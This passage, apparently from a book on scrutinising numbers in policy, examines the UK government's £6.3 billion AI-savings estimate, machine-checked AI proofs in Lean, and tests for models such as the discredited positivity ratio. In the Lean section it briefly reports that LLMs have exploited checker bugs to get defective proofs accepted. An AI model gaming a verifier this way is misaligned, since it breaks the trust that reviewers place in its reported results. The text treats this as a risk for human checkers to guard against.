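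The paper shows how much the description of a job can affect its score. The researchers scored two standard lists of what an economist does. The O*NET list averaged 0.65 and the international one averaged 0.74, on either side of the 0.7 threshold that other studies have used to call a job automatable. They use this to argue for scoring real adverts instead of standard lists, and their 2,773 adverts for economists do show a wide spread. But adverts are descriptions too, and they acknowledge that employers write adverts to attract applicants and may leave out dull administrative work, which would make the estimated savings too low. The researchers also left out pensions and employers' taxes, which can add as much as 40% to a salary.

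None of these tests compared a score with an outcome, such as the time workers saved once they had an AI tool. A GDS trial allows a rough comparison. In the trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a standard working day. The £6.3 billion is about 31% of salaries, which is about five times the share of time saved in the trial.

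The trial and the estimate need not agree, because the trial tested one general-purpose tool, Copilot, while the estimate is supposed to cover everything AI could do once departments had reorganised around it. AI has also improved greatly since a 2024 model assigned these scores, so the potential today could be above £6.3 billion. But a department deciding what to buy next year would learn more from the trial.

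Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, also questioned the 26-minute figure in a letter to the head of the Cabinet Office, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026). He asked how officials had calculated this "curiously specific" number and whether anyone had subtracted the cost of licences and training. He presumed that staff had reported their own savings, which might not match the time they actually saved.

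### A thousand pounds an hour

In April 2026 the estimate became part of official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) advises departments on how to justify spending on technology, and lists the £6.3 billion under the heading "Size of the prize". It splits the total into £1.1 billion of cost reductions and £5.2 billion of productivity gains, "equating to 5.2m working hours".

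Dividing £5.2 billion by 5.2 million hours gives £1,000 an hour. The average civil servant in the paper earns £39,819 for a 37-hour week, or about £21 an hour, so something must be wrong.

Ledingham and colleagues wrote that automating the high-exposure tasks would free 5.2 million hours *per week*. That is about 270 million hours a year, so £5.2 billion works out at £19 an hour. This is a little below the average wage, as one would expect if AI mostly takes over work done by junior staff. The £5.2 billion figure is right, but the guidance leaves out "per week" after the hours. The mistake may have started in the paper, where a footnote gives an upper estimate of £10 billion and "9.6m working hours", also without "per week". A PDF of the guidance dated February 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework* (2026), has the same mistake.

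A reader without special knowledge can catch this error by dividing one number by the other, comparing the result with roughly what people earn, and checking the paper to see which number is wrong. The error doesn't affect the headline, but a department that accepted the stated hours and valued them at £20 each would get £104 million instead of £5.2 billion.

The same chapter has two more such errors. It gives 3.5 hours a week as the time health workers spend on clinical documentation, just after stating that documentation takes nearly a third of their working hours. A third of a 40-hour week is about 13 hours, and Ledingham and colleagues, who seem to be citing the same research, give 13.5. The chapter also converts 26 minutes a day into "nearly 2 working weeks" a year. Over 225 working days, that adds up to about 13 working days, which is nearly two weeks if counted as calendar days but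 more than two and a half working weeks. All three mistakes understate AI's potential, which suggests carelessness rather than salesmanship. They may well be human mistakes. Either way, they got into print because nobody compared the numbers with others in the same chapter or in the paper behind it.

The wording of the guidance does make the estimate look stronger than it is. The guidance describes the LLM as scoring each task's potential for augmentation or automation "by current AI tools", but the instructions to the LLM mention only "GPT technology" and don't contain the word "current". As with the £36 billion, this makes a judgement about what AI might do look like a finding about what it can do now.

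The guidance also calls the whole £6.3 billion "potential annual savings". Only the £1.1 billion would reduce government spending, and only if the government cut the posts. The other £5.2 billion is the value of time that staff could spend on other work. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at GlobalData, made the same objection to the Copilot trial, telling Verdict, "Time saved is added value. It is not a saving." Freed time can be very valuable to the public, but it doesn't give the government money to spend elsewhere.

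GDS sensibly advises departments to test the main assumptions behind their estimates, model best and worst cases, and avoid counting the same benefit twice. But it gives no range for its own £6.3 billion estimate, although the paper contains the information needed to work one out. GDS has put its code online and directs readers to it, so departments can run the analysis on their own jobs. Most of the assumptions are in the paper or its appendix, and anyone can check the arithmetic in this chapter in an afternoon.

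### Surplus staff in Wellington

Bad staffing figures don't always come from AI. In New Zealand, a report on Wellington's council by the consultancy Deloitte put the number of surplus staff at 330, a figure that later became 284. It is natural to suspect an LLM, because Deloitte's reports for governments in Australia and Canada had contained invented references.

The Wellington mayor's remarks about AI, Deloitte's statements about its own work, and the errors in the data are separate pieces of evidence. A politician's remark about AI can't establish how a consultancy counted posts. The errors in the staff data may be human, since people also put employees in the wrong row of a spreadsheet without using AI. The correction removed 46 people from the total, or 14%, which matters a great deal to those people whatever caused the mistake.

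A staff count is easier to correct than an exposure score, because a council can check the count against its payroll. It has no similar record of which posts are surplus, since that depends on what someone thinks the council should do.

### £400 billion by 2030

Another British estimate has been in use for years with much less scrutiny. Research that Google commissioned in 2023 estimated that AI would be worth £400 billion to the whole British economy by 2030. The CBI, the country's main employers' organisation, has since repeated the figure in a briefing that calls for a national plan for technology adoption. The briefing says digital technology could add £520 billion by 2030, "with AI alone contributing £400 billion".

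Google sells AI, so it has an interest in a large number. That doesn't make the number wrong, but readers should know where it came from, and the CBI's sentence identifies the source only by a footnote number. Someone who hears the figure from an employers' organisation may well count it as a separate estimate.

The sentence also leaves out a unit, much as the GDS guidance did. The £400 billion "by 2030" could be a total built up over several years or the amount by which the economy will be larger in 2030. If it is a total spread evenly over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, it comes to £57 billion a year. If a speaker at the end of 2026 promises that the same £400 billion is still to come by 2030, it comes to £100 billion a year for four years.

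People can easily keep using estimates like these because nothing forces them to stop. Parliament questioned the £45 billion figure within weeks, but a minister was still quoting it, with more careful wording, sixteen months after its launch. The £400 billion figure does have a date, so in 2030 economists can compare it with what happened, if they can agree on what it was supposed to measure.

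## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

The estimates of what AI could save the British government depend on judgements that nobody can prove. Mathematicians can use a much stricter standard, because a computer can check whether a proof's conclusion follows from its premises. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs about famous open problems that passed this check. Readers have good reason to trust those proofs, but only for the exact statements that the computer checked.

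### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. The proof can come from a mathematician, an LLM or a blind search. Lean turns it into an explicit chain of steps and passes it to a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a step only if it applies one of a fixed set of rules to an axiom, a definition or something already proved, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers therefore don't have to trust the author, which is important when the author is an LLM that may also write false proofs in ordinary prose.

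Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, notes that LLMs have found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers that let them get defective proofs accepted. Running a proof through a second checker written by other people reduces that risk. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the result, so a careful reader uses Lean's command to list every axiom the proof depends on. Even so, Boldt considers a formal proof much more likely to be correct than a long and novel informal one.

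### A true theorem about trade

A bigger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what readers think it means. Here is a small example in Lean, where m stands for US imports of goods from some country and x for US exports to it:

`theorem no_surplus (x m : ℕ) : ¬ (m - x < 0)`

In words, imports (m) minus exports (x) is never less than zero, which would mean the United States never has a trade surplus with any country. In fact it has one with Singapore and one with Brazil. Lean's kernel still accepts a one-line proof, because ℕ restricts x and m to whole numbers from zero upwards, and Lean defines subtraction on those numbers to stop at zero. If imports are 7 and exports are 10, m − x comes out as 0. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, which allows negative numbers, makes the statement false, since 7 − 10 is then −3.

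The proof is correct, so further checking by the kernel would not reveal the problem. Somebody has to read the definitions and compare them with what the author says the theorem shows.

### Was it Yang–Mills theory?

Yang–Mills theory describes forces such as the one that binds the particles inside an atomic nucleus. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-made proof that it is, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, and brought the proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross.

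The committee spent its time on the problem that the trade example illustrates. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

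They also concluded that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on. The kernel can't detect this either, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who is credited.

The length of a proof has little to do with how hard it is to check the statement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November, which reportedly runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. But the hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, using definitions already in mathlib, Lean's shared library. Anyone who confirms that those lines are what was proved can leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel. Statements about Yang–Mills theory are much harder to check, because defining the theory formally is a large part of the problem. OpenAI's September proof about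 fluid flow under an outside force is far shorter, at about 230,000 lines, but it led to a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

### A hypothesis refuted several times over

3-SAT is a standard puzzle in computer science. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With n variables there are 2^n choices to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used the hypothesis as an assumption in hundreds of results about how hard other problems are.

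On 26 October OpenAI announced an AI-made proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic soon followed with its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both came with Lean proofs. The website hosting Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

People soon had evidence besides the Lean proof. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof by 28 October. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler refutation. These later proofs help people understand why the hypothesis fails. They also check the formal statement, because their authors started from the hypothesis's ordinary meaning,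 so a mistake in OpenAI's Lean definitions would not have carried over.

Fortnow also mentions that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but a reader who wants the exact speed in the paper has to rely on the prose proof.

Refuting an assumption does not refute everything derived from it, so WIRED overstated the result with a headline saying it had made decades of computer science research "irrelevant". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old results survive, with slightly different exponents, under an older and weaker assumption from 1990. That assumption is still unproved.

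### From a running time to real sizes

In OpenAI's paper, the new algorithm takes about 2^(C·n·log log n / √(log n)) steps, where C is a constant the formula doesn't specify and the logarithms are to base 2. This asymptotic running time describes how the work grows as n becomes very large. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually beats any method that takes 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed positive number.

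The theorem would be true whether C were 1 or 10, but C affects how large n must be before the algorithm beats trying every combination. If C were 1, n would have to pass 65,536, and if C were 10, n would have to be about 2^20,500, a number with about 6,200 digits.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, on puzzles with as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best existing methods at about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements, worked out with Claude models, lower this to about 2^420. The observable universe contains something like 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write down even the smaller puzzle. Neither company presented its algorithm as being for practical use.

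### Were the encryption standards at risk?

The same issue arose in November with encryption already in use. Lattice cryptography is a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers, and two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it. Most web browsers support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it in their designs. On 30 November Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography, most prominently a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind these standards.

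Lean could confirm that the theorems followed from their premises, but cryptographers had to judge whether anyone's messages were at risk. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them two weeks earlier, and their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. The panel found that against the current standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, and under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

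The theorem describes what happens as one dimension of the system grows. The two standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing something else, so the theorem does not predict how they behave.

The result still matters. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and nobody yet knows whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The panel recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support and making individual systems easy to replace.

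The experts largely agreed on what to do now. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for the moment, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was the greater danger. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Ryan had expected the full implications to take weeks or months to sort out, so these are best treated as early assessments.

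On 2 December, American officials separately announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the problem was in older systems and that the lattice standards were "doing fine".

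The public therefore had machine-checked proofs of the findings that called for no emergency action, but no details of the findings that worried officials more. An official who heard only that AI had found an attack on post-quantum encryption might well have postponed the switch to it. The panel and NIST both advised going ahead, because the older systems are far easier for a quantum computer to break. To make the right decision, that official needed to know which systems each finding affected and how much computation each attack required, but did not need the proofs.

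### Should AI-made proofs face a higher standard?

Mathematicians had begun to set rules before most of this happened. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks authors to disclose the tools they used, try to find and credit earlier work, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". It says that only humans should be authors and that they remain responsible for errors. It also warns that formal proofs can mislead when the computer's version of a concept differs from the human one. The Yang–Mills committee had to check for such a difference five months later. The declaration advises policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases.

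AI companies have not always worked this way. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts under its own name, with no human authors, and about half were unverified at the time, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

In August, Boldt proposed that anyone reporting a result from an LLM should supply a formal proof, the exact prompts and software, and an explanation in their own words, since LLMs tend to spell out routine steps and hurry through the new idea. He expects the objection that this is unfair because other mathematicians don't face the same demands. He replies that people who use LLMs do much less work and should carry a heavier burden of proof, partly to protect referees from a flood of poor papers.

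Lean users had argued about a similar proposal in Buzzard, Rute and colleagues' *Discussion* (2025). The mathematician Emily Riehl wanted AI-written proofs to come with formal verification. Timothy Chow objected that an argument's origin shouldn't matter if people have properly vetted it. Riehl answered that a human proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page. Someone can often fill in a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

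Chow came to think that a double standard might not be so bad, but he saw practical problems. There is no clear line between human and AI proofs, and he had once helped award a prize to a proof that relied on a commercial algebra program. A strict rule would also encourage lying, because mathematicians who admitted to an LLM's help could face months of extra work that they would avoid by denying it. Jason Rute, another participant, had already met a doctoral student who was hiding such help.

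Riehl's point about evidence is good, but it applies to any argument whose author can't answer questions about it, including a human author. Asking everyone to formalise their most delicate steps would remove the need to find out who used an LLM. The request looked unrealistic in 2025. Chow mentioned two mathematicians who had struggled for days to formalise a fact too simple to need a proof in an ordinary paper. The request is much more reasonable now that LLMs write Lean proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long.

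### The tariff formula in Lean

Someone could also formalise part of a policy model. Lean could certify that the formula's tariff balances trade with one country, given USTR's assumptions about how tariffs affect prices and imports. Formalising the formula would also have exposed the missing minus sign, because with the elasticity ε entered as 4 instead of −4, Lean's kernel would reject any proof that Vietnam's tariff is +90.4%.

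The minus sign was a harmless mistake, but setting the pass-through φ at 0.25 was a serious one. A proof in Lean would take that number as a premise, and the kernel can't check it against what importers paid in 2018. Similarly, a formal version of the £6.3 billion estimate for the Civil Service would have to assume that AI can do every task that an LLM scored at 0.7 or more. The proof would be valid and the estimate exactly as doubtful as before, but a minister could then make the estimate more persuasive by calling it "mathematically verified".

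Writing out the premises would still help critics see what to challenge. But most policy models are about how people, prices or technology will behave, and there are no agreed axioms for any of those. The exceptions are questions about the rules themselves. A finance ministry could prove that nobody who earns more takes home less under a proposed tax schedule, because the schedule consists entirely of definitions. The ministry would need data to find out whether people would work longer hours under it.

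## How can a reviewer tell whether the mathematics does any work?

Reviewers have to test most policy models without a formal proof. One way is the removal test, which means deleting the mathematics to see what changes. There are at least seven other tests, and the quickest take a few minutes with a calculator. A celebrated result in psychology does badly on nearly all of them, yet it went unrefuted for eight years.

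### A threshold of 2.9013

In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed in *American Psychologist* that people flourish if they have at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one, and languish if they have fewer. They also gave an upper limit of 11.6346, and said the same threshold held for individuals, couples and groups of any size. Other scholars had cited the paper 322 times by April 2013, and the paperback of Fredrickson's popular book advertised "the 3-to-1 Ratio That Will Change Your Life".

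The number came from three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a deliberately simplified model of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid:

dX/dτ = −σX + σY
dY/dτ = rX − Y − XZ
dZ/dτ = −bZ + XY

X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences, and each line gives how fast one of them changes over time (τ). The other three letters are fixed numbers that describe the fluid. The most important is r, which is roughly how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. Above a critical value of r, steady circulation becomes unstable and the motion is usually chaotic.

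Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, reconstructed how Losada and his co-authors got from there to human emotions over three papers:

1. In the 1990s Losada studied 60 business teams of eight people in meetings, while observers coded what they said. He counted the strong statistical links between members' behaviour, which he called nexi. High-performing teams averaged 32, medium ones 22 and low ones 18.
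2. In 1999 he declared that three features of a meeting follow the Lorenz equations. X was asking questions versus arguing a case, Y was talk about others versus talk about oneself, and Z was the ratio of positive to negative remarks. He set r equal to the number of nexi.
3. In 2004 he and Emily Heaphy took r − 1, which is where Z sits when the circulation is steady, subtracted 16 and divided by b, which is 8/3. This gave a formula for the positivity ratio of a team with c nexi: (c − 17) ÷ 8/3.
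4. In 2005 Fredrickson and Losada put the critical value of r into that formula. With σ = 10 and b = 8/3 it is 24.7368, and (24.7368 − 17) ÷ 8/3 = 2.9013.

The arithmetic in the last step is correct, but the second step has almost no support. Before using equations like these, a researcher has to define quantities that change smoothly over time, give reasons to think that they depend only on each other's present values, and justify the particular equations. Losada published no measurements of X, Y and Z over time. He multiplied X by Y because the two "interact", a reason that would have justified many other formulas equally well. His choices had little in common except that they reproduced Lorenz's equations. Those equations describe a fluid in which buoyancy matters, and he remarked that good teams worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere.

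The third step is also unjustified. The 16 in the formula is the value at which Losada started his computer simulation. For the high-performing teams, the long-run behaviour of the equations doesn't depend on the starting value, so a formula describing that behaviour shouldn't include it.

### Test 1: recompute the totals and units

A reviewer can first add up the parts, divide one reported number by another, and see whether the units make sense. Dividing pounds by hours showed that British guidance had valued civil servants' time at £1,000 an hour. Software can do some of this. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that uses an LLM to check a manuscript for percentages that don't sum to 100, totals that don't match their components, and sample sizes that change between sections without explanation.

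Units are a problem for the positivity equations. Lorenz's X and Y are pure numbers that vary between positive and negative. Losada did not explain whether his X was the ratio of questions to arguments or the difference between them, and Brown and his co-authors point out that neither works. A ratio of two counts can't be negative, and a difference can be negative but has units. Five more questions than arguments per minute is 300 more per hour, but X in Lorenz's equations can't depend on the unit of time.

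When a reviewer recomputes a paper's totals, small mismatches are often just rounding. Matching totals are easy to overrate, because they show only that the reported numbers agree with each other. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI agents, separates this kind of check from checks against outside evidence.

### Test 2: check that the reported statistics are possible

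Suppose 25 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, gives the example of a hypothetical paper that reports a mean of 6.98. A total of 174 gives 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so no set of answers can produce 6.98. This check is called the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Nick Brown, the first author of the positivity critique, later devised it with James Heathers.

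GRIM works best on small samples. With 25 people, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so the test would catch about three-quarters of randomly mistyped means. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test catches nothing. GRIM also needs whole-number answers, so it doesn't work on positivity ratios.

A GRIM failure may have an innocent cause, for instance if a participant skipped a question and the author reported the full sample size. It may also make no difference to the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models* pools animal studies of a plant compound. Seven of the 11 studies testable with GRIM showed possible inconsistencies, but leaving out all seven did not materially change the combined result.

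The program statcheck does a similar check on p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Statcheck recalculates it from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, which psychologists normally report beside it, and compares the result with the reported value. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. About half the papers had at least one inconsistency, and one in eight had an error large enough that it may have changed a statistical conclusion.

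Statcheck can flag results that are correct. Researchers often have to raise a p-value to correct for running many tests or for data that break a test's assumptions. They then report the corrected p-value beside the original statistic, and the two no longer match. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) reports that the program flagged 35 results in two of psychologist Thomas Schmidt's own papers, of which five were real mistakes and 30 were false alarms. His laboratory uses these corrections routinely, so the rate of false alarms elsewhere is probably lower. More worryingly, he argues, a paper that omits a correction it needed will pass.

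Statcheck still seems useful. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that adopted the program and two similar ones that didn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals that used it. The journals weren't randomly assigned, so other reforms may explain part of the difference.

The positivity papers contain an impossible average that a reviewer can spot without software. In Losada's simulation of a high-performing team, which he said matched the general characteristics of his data, the ratio of positive to negative remarks swings between about 10 and 50. The 2004 paper gives the measured average for those teams as 5.614, but an average can't be lower than the lowest value, which here is about 10.

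Fredrickson and Losada reported a difference that was statistically significant at the 0.05 level in one of the two groups of students they studied. In *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) recalculated the p-value as 0.054, just above that threshold. They got this figure with a one-sided test, which gives half the p-value of the usual two-sided test.

### Test 3: try a one-line rule

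If a one-line rule using the same inputs does as well as the model, the rest of the model needs another justification. For example, multiplying the Civil Service wage bill by 30.1% came within about 2% of the £6.3 billion estimate of AI's potential value there.

The 2004 paper presented a close match between its formula and the teams' measured ratios as validation of the model. The last column here comes from an ordinary straight line fitted to the three measured ratios:

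| Teams | Nexi | Measured ratio | Formula from the Lorenz model | Fitted straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing | 32 | 5.614 | 5.625 | 5.613 |
| Medium | 22 | 1.855 | 1.875 | 1.860 |
| Low-performing | 18 | 0.363 | 0.375 | 0.359 |

The straight line fits slightly better, and it has no threshold anywhere. That isn't surprising, since (c − 17) ÷ 8/3 is itself the equation of a straight line. The match therefore gives no support to the fluid dynamics. (The three measured averages also lie remarkably close to a line for something that came out of business meetings. A reviewer could reasonably have asked to see the data behind them.)

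The comparison should use cases that neither the rule nor the model was built on, because a rule fitted to the test cases has an unfair advantage. It should also include the cases that matter most. Predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's works fairly well on most days, but it is useless the day before a storm, when people most need a forecast.

### Test 4: move the inputs

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. Brown and his co-authors did this for the threshold. Saltzman, whose work Lorenz built on, had picked σ = 10 for convenience. They suggest that if people counted in base 16, he might have picked 16, and the threshold would be 4.17. Changing the starting value of 16 has an even larger effect. Replacing it with 10 gives a threshold of 5.15, and replacing it with 24 gives −0.10, which would class everybody as flourishing.

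Changing one input at a time shows that an input matters, but not how much of the total uncertainty it accounts for. For that, statisticians use the first-order index:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the model's output and X is one of its inputs. E[Y|X] is the average output when X is fixed at one value and all the other inputs vary over their plausible ranges. Each plausible value of X gives one such average. Var, the variance, measures how widely a set of numbers is spread, so S is the variance of those averages as a share of the output's total variance. An input with S near 1 accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the output, and one with S near 0 has little effect on its own.

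Take a council that wants to know what an AI tool for drafting letters would save it each year:

saving = letters × minutes saved per letter ÷ 60 × hourly cost of staff

Suppose that the inputs are independent and that every value in each range is equally likely:

| Input | Central value | Range | Source | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per year | 100,000 | ±2% | Counted | 0.001 |
| Hourly cost | £24 | ±5% | Payroll | 0.004 |
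| Minutes saved per letter | 5 | 1 to 9 | A manager's guess | 0.995 |

The central estimate is £200,000. The average falls to £40,000 if the tool saves one minute per letter and rises to £360,000 if it saves nine. The number of minutes saved is a guess, and it accounts for 99.5% of the variance, even though the other two inputs come from good records and the business case would look well documented.

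The index also shows where to spend money on better evidence. The standard deviation of the estimate is about £93,000, and a perfect count of the letters would reduce it by £35. Timing some staff with and without the tool would narrow the range to between four and six minutes and reduce the standard deviation to about £24,000.

These results depend on honest input ranges. If the manager had written "4.9 to 5.1 minutes", the index for the guess would drop to 0.12 and the hourly cost would appear to drive 76% of the variance. The first-order index can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. If an output is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, both first-order indices are zero, even though together the inputs determine the output completely. A related measure, the total-effect index, does detect such inputs. Varying the inputs also can't show what the formula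 leaves out, such as the time staff will spend correcting the letters.

A reviewer can do a sensitivity analysis of a formula this short in a spreadsheet. For a large model, the reviewer may have to run the model thousands of times, which requires its code. Sensitivity analysis also exposed flaws in an influential energy model, discussed later.

### Test 5: use cases with known answers, and absurd ones

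If the right answer is known, the model should produce it. A statistician can simulate data with a known effect, run the method and see whether it finds the effect. USTR's tariff formula fails on an easy case. If a country has no trade barriers but sells more to the United States than it buys from it, the formula still produces a positive figure for the tariff that the country "charges".

Mathematicians already knew a great deal about how the Lorenz equations behave. The equations settle to a steady state when r is 22, but Fredrickson and Losada described the medium-performing teams, which had that value, as ending up in a repeating cycle. Chaos continues, mixed with stretches of regular behaviour, until r reaches at least 200 or so, but their upper limit of 11.6346 apparently rests on the idea that chaos ends when r passes about 48.

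A reader without that knowledge could have tested the formula on a married couple. If nexi are links from one member to another, as Brown and his co-authors infer, eight people can have at most 8 × 7 = 56 and two people at most two. For the couple, the formula gives (2 − 17) ÷ 8/3, or −5.6 positive remarks for every negative one. No group of fewer than six people could reach the threshold, however happy its members were.

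Testing with absurd inputs can make a good model look bad. An equation for population growth may produce half a person, which does no harm when the population is in the millions. A fair test uses inputs within the range that the authors claim for the model. Couples were within that range because Fredrickson and Losada had named them.

### Test 6: trace each input to its source

Each number in a model is a measurement, an estimate or a guess, but the equation doesn't show which. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, blamed poor handling of uncertainty partly on a prejudice that mathematical language is inherently precise. They proposed a notation for numbers used in policy called NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree). For the council's guess, the numeral is 5, the unit is minutes per letter and the spread is plus or minus 4. The assessment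 is a judgement of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree describes how somebody arrived at it, usually with a score from 0 to 4 on questions such as how much direct evidence there was and whether anyone has checked it against an independent source.

The pedigree of 2.9013 looks like this:

| Input | Where it came from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 10 | Saltzman's illustration of convection in fluids, 1962 | A convenient choice |
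| b = 8/3 | The same | A convenient choice |
| 16 | The starting value of Losada's simulation | A convenient choice |
| r = number of nexi | Losada's decision in 1999 | An assumption |

None of these is a measurement of anybody's emotions. Losada did count nexi in real meetings, but that count was used to compare the 2004 formula with the teams. The calculation of 2.9013 uses only the critical value of r.

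Tracing also means reading the papers that an author cites. Fredrickson and Losada wrote in 2005 that Losada had matched the model to his data statistically in 1999. Brown and his co-authors found no such comparison in the 1999 paper or the one from 2004. The 2005 paper also described its butterfly-shaped plots as "derived from the empirical time series", but they were computer simulations of the Lorenz equations.

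Pedigree scores are judgements, and two reviewers may well give different ones. A number can also have an excellent pedigree but measure the wrong quantity. USTR, for example, used the pass-through of tariffs to retail prices where it needed the pass-through to import prices. It makes sense to combine this test with sensitivity analysis and begin with any input that has a high sensitivity index and a weak source. In the council's case, that input is the minutes saved per letter.

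### Test 7: ask what would have counted against the claim

Fredrickson and Losada collected their own data from two groups of students, 188 in total, and classified each student as flourishing or not. The average ratio in the first group was 3.2 for flourishing students and 2.3 for the others. In the second group, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1. Fredrickson and Losada considered it critical that 2.9 lay between the two averages in each group.

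The two groups' average ratios fall on either side of 2.9, but they also fall on either side of 2.5 and 3.1. More seriously, the averages would look much the same if well-being rose steadily with the ratio and nothing special happened at 2.9. Splitting the students into two categories discarded the information needed to distinguish a threshold from a straight line. The result is evidence that the ratio has some connection with flourishing, but it could not have counted against a steady rise.

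If 2.9013 is a real threshold, nearly all the students who weren't flourishing should fall below it, which is a much riskier prediction. The raw data no longer exist, but Brown and colleagues estimated the spread of the ratios from the published averages and test statistics, assuming it was the same for flourishing and non-flourishing students. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 36% of the students who weren't flourishing were above the threshold. Ratios can't be negative, so a bell curve is a rough fit, but on any distribution with that spread, some of those students must have had ratios above 3.6.

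Fredrickson explained studies that find no benefit from positive emotions by saying that the benefits become reliably detectable only above the tipping point. Given that explanation, a study supports the theory whether or not it finds a benefit.

A reviewer can ask this question in a minute, but answering it may take a new experiment. New theories deserve some patience, because researchers may not yet know enough to make a precise prediction. That reason for patience didn't apply to Fredrickson and Losada, who had made a prediction to five significant digits.

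### What the journal withdrew and what Fredrickson kept

Three researchers who were trying to connect Losada's work with their own had already written in 2008 that the reasoning behind the equations was unclear, and the mathematician Andrés Navas published a short critique in French in 2011, but neither criticism had much effect. Retraction Watch's *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn* recounts that Brown, a graduate student in psychology, then contacted Alan Sokal, a physicist known for getting a deliberately nonsensical paper into a cultural-studies journal in 1996. Together with the psychologist Harris Friedman, they published their critique in July 2013 in the same journal as the original paper.

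The journal invited both authors to reply, but Losada chose not to. Fredrickson (2013), in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, accepted that there was reason to question the mathematics and wrote that she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to defend it on her own. Readers had relied on both authors, and she had relied on Losada for the mathematics, as John Hardwig said scientists must rely on their co-authors.

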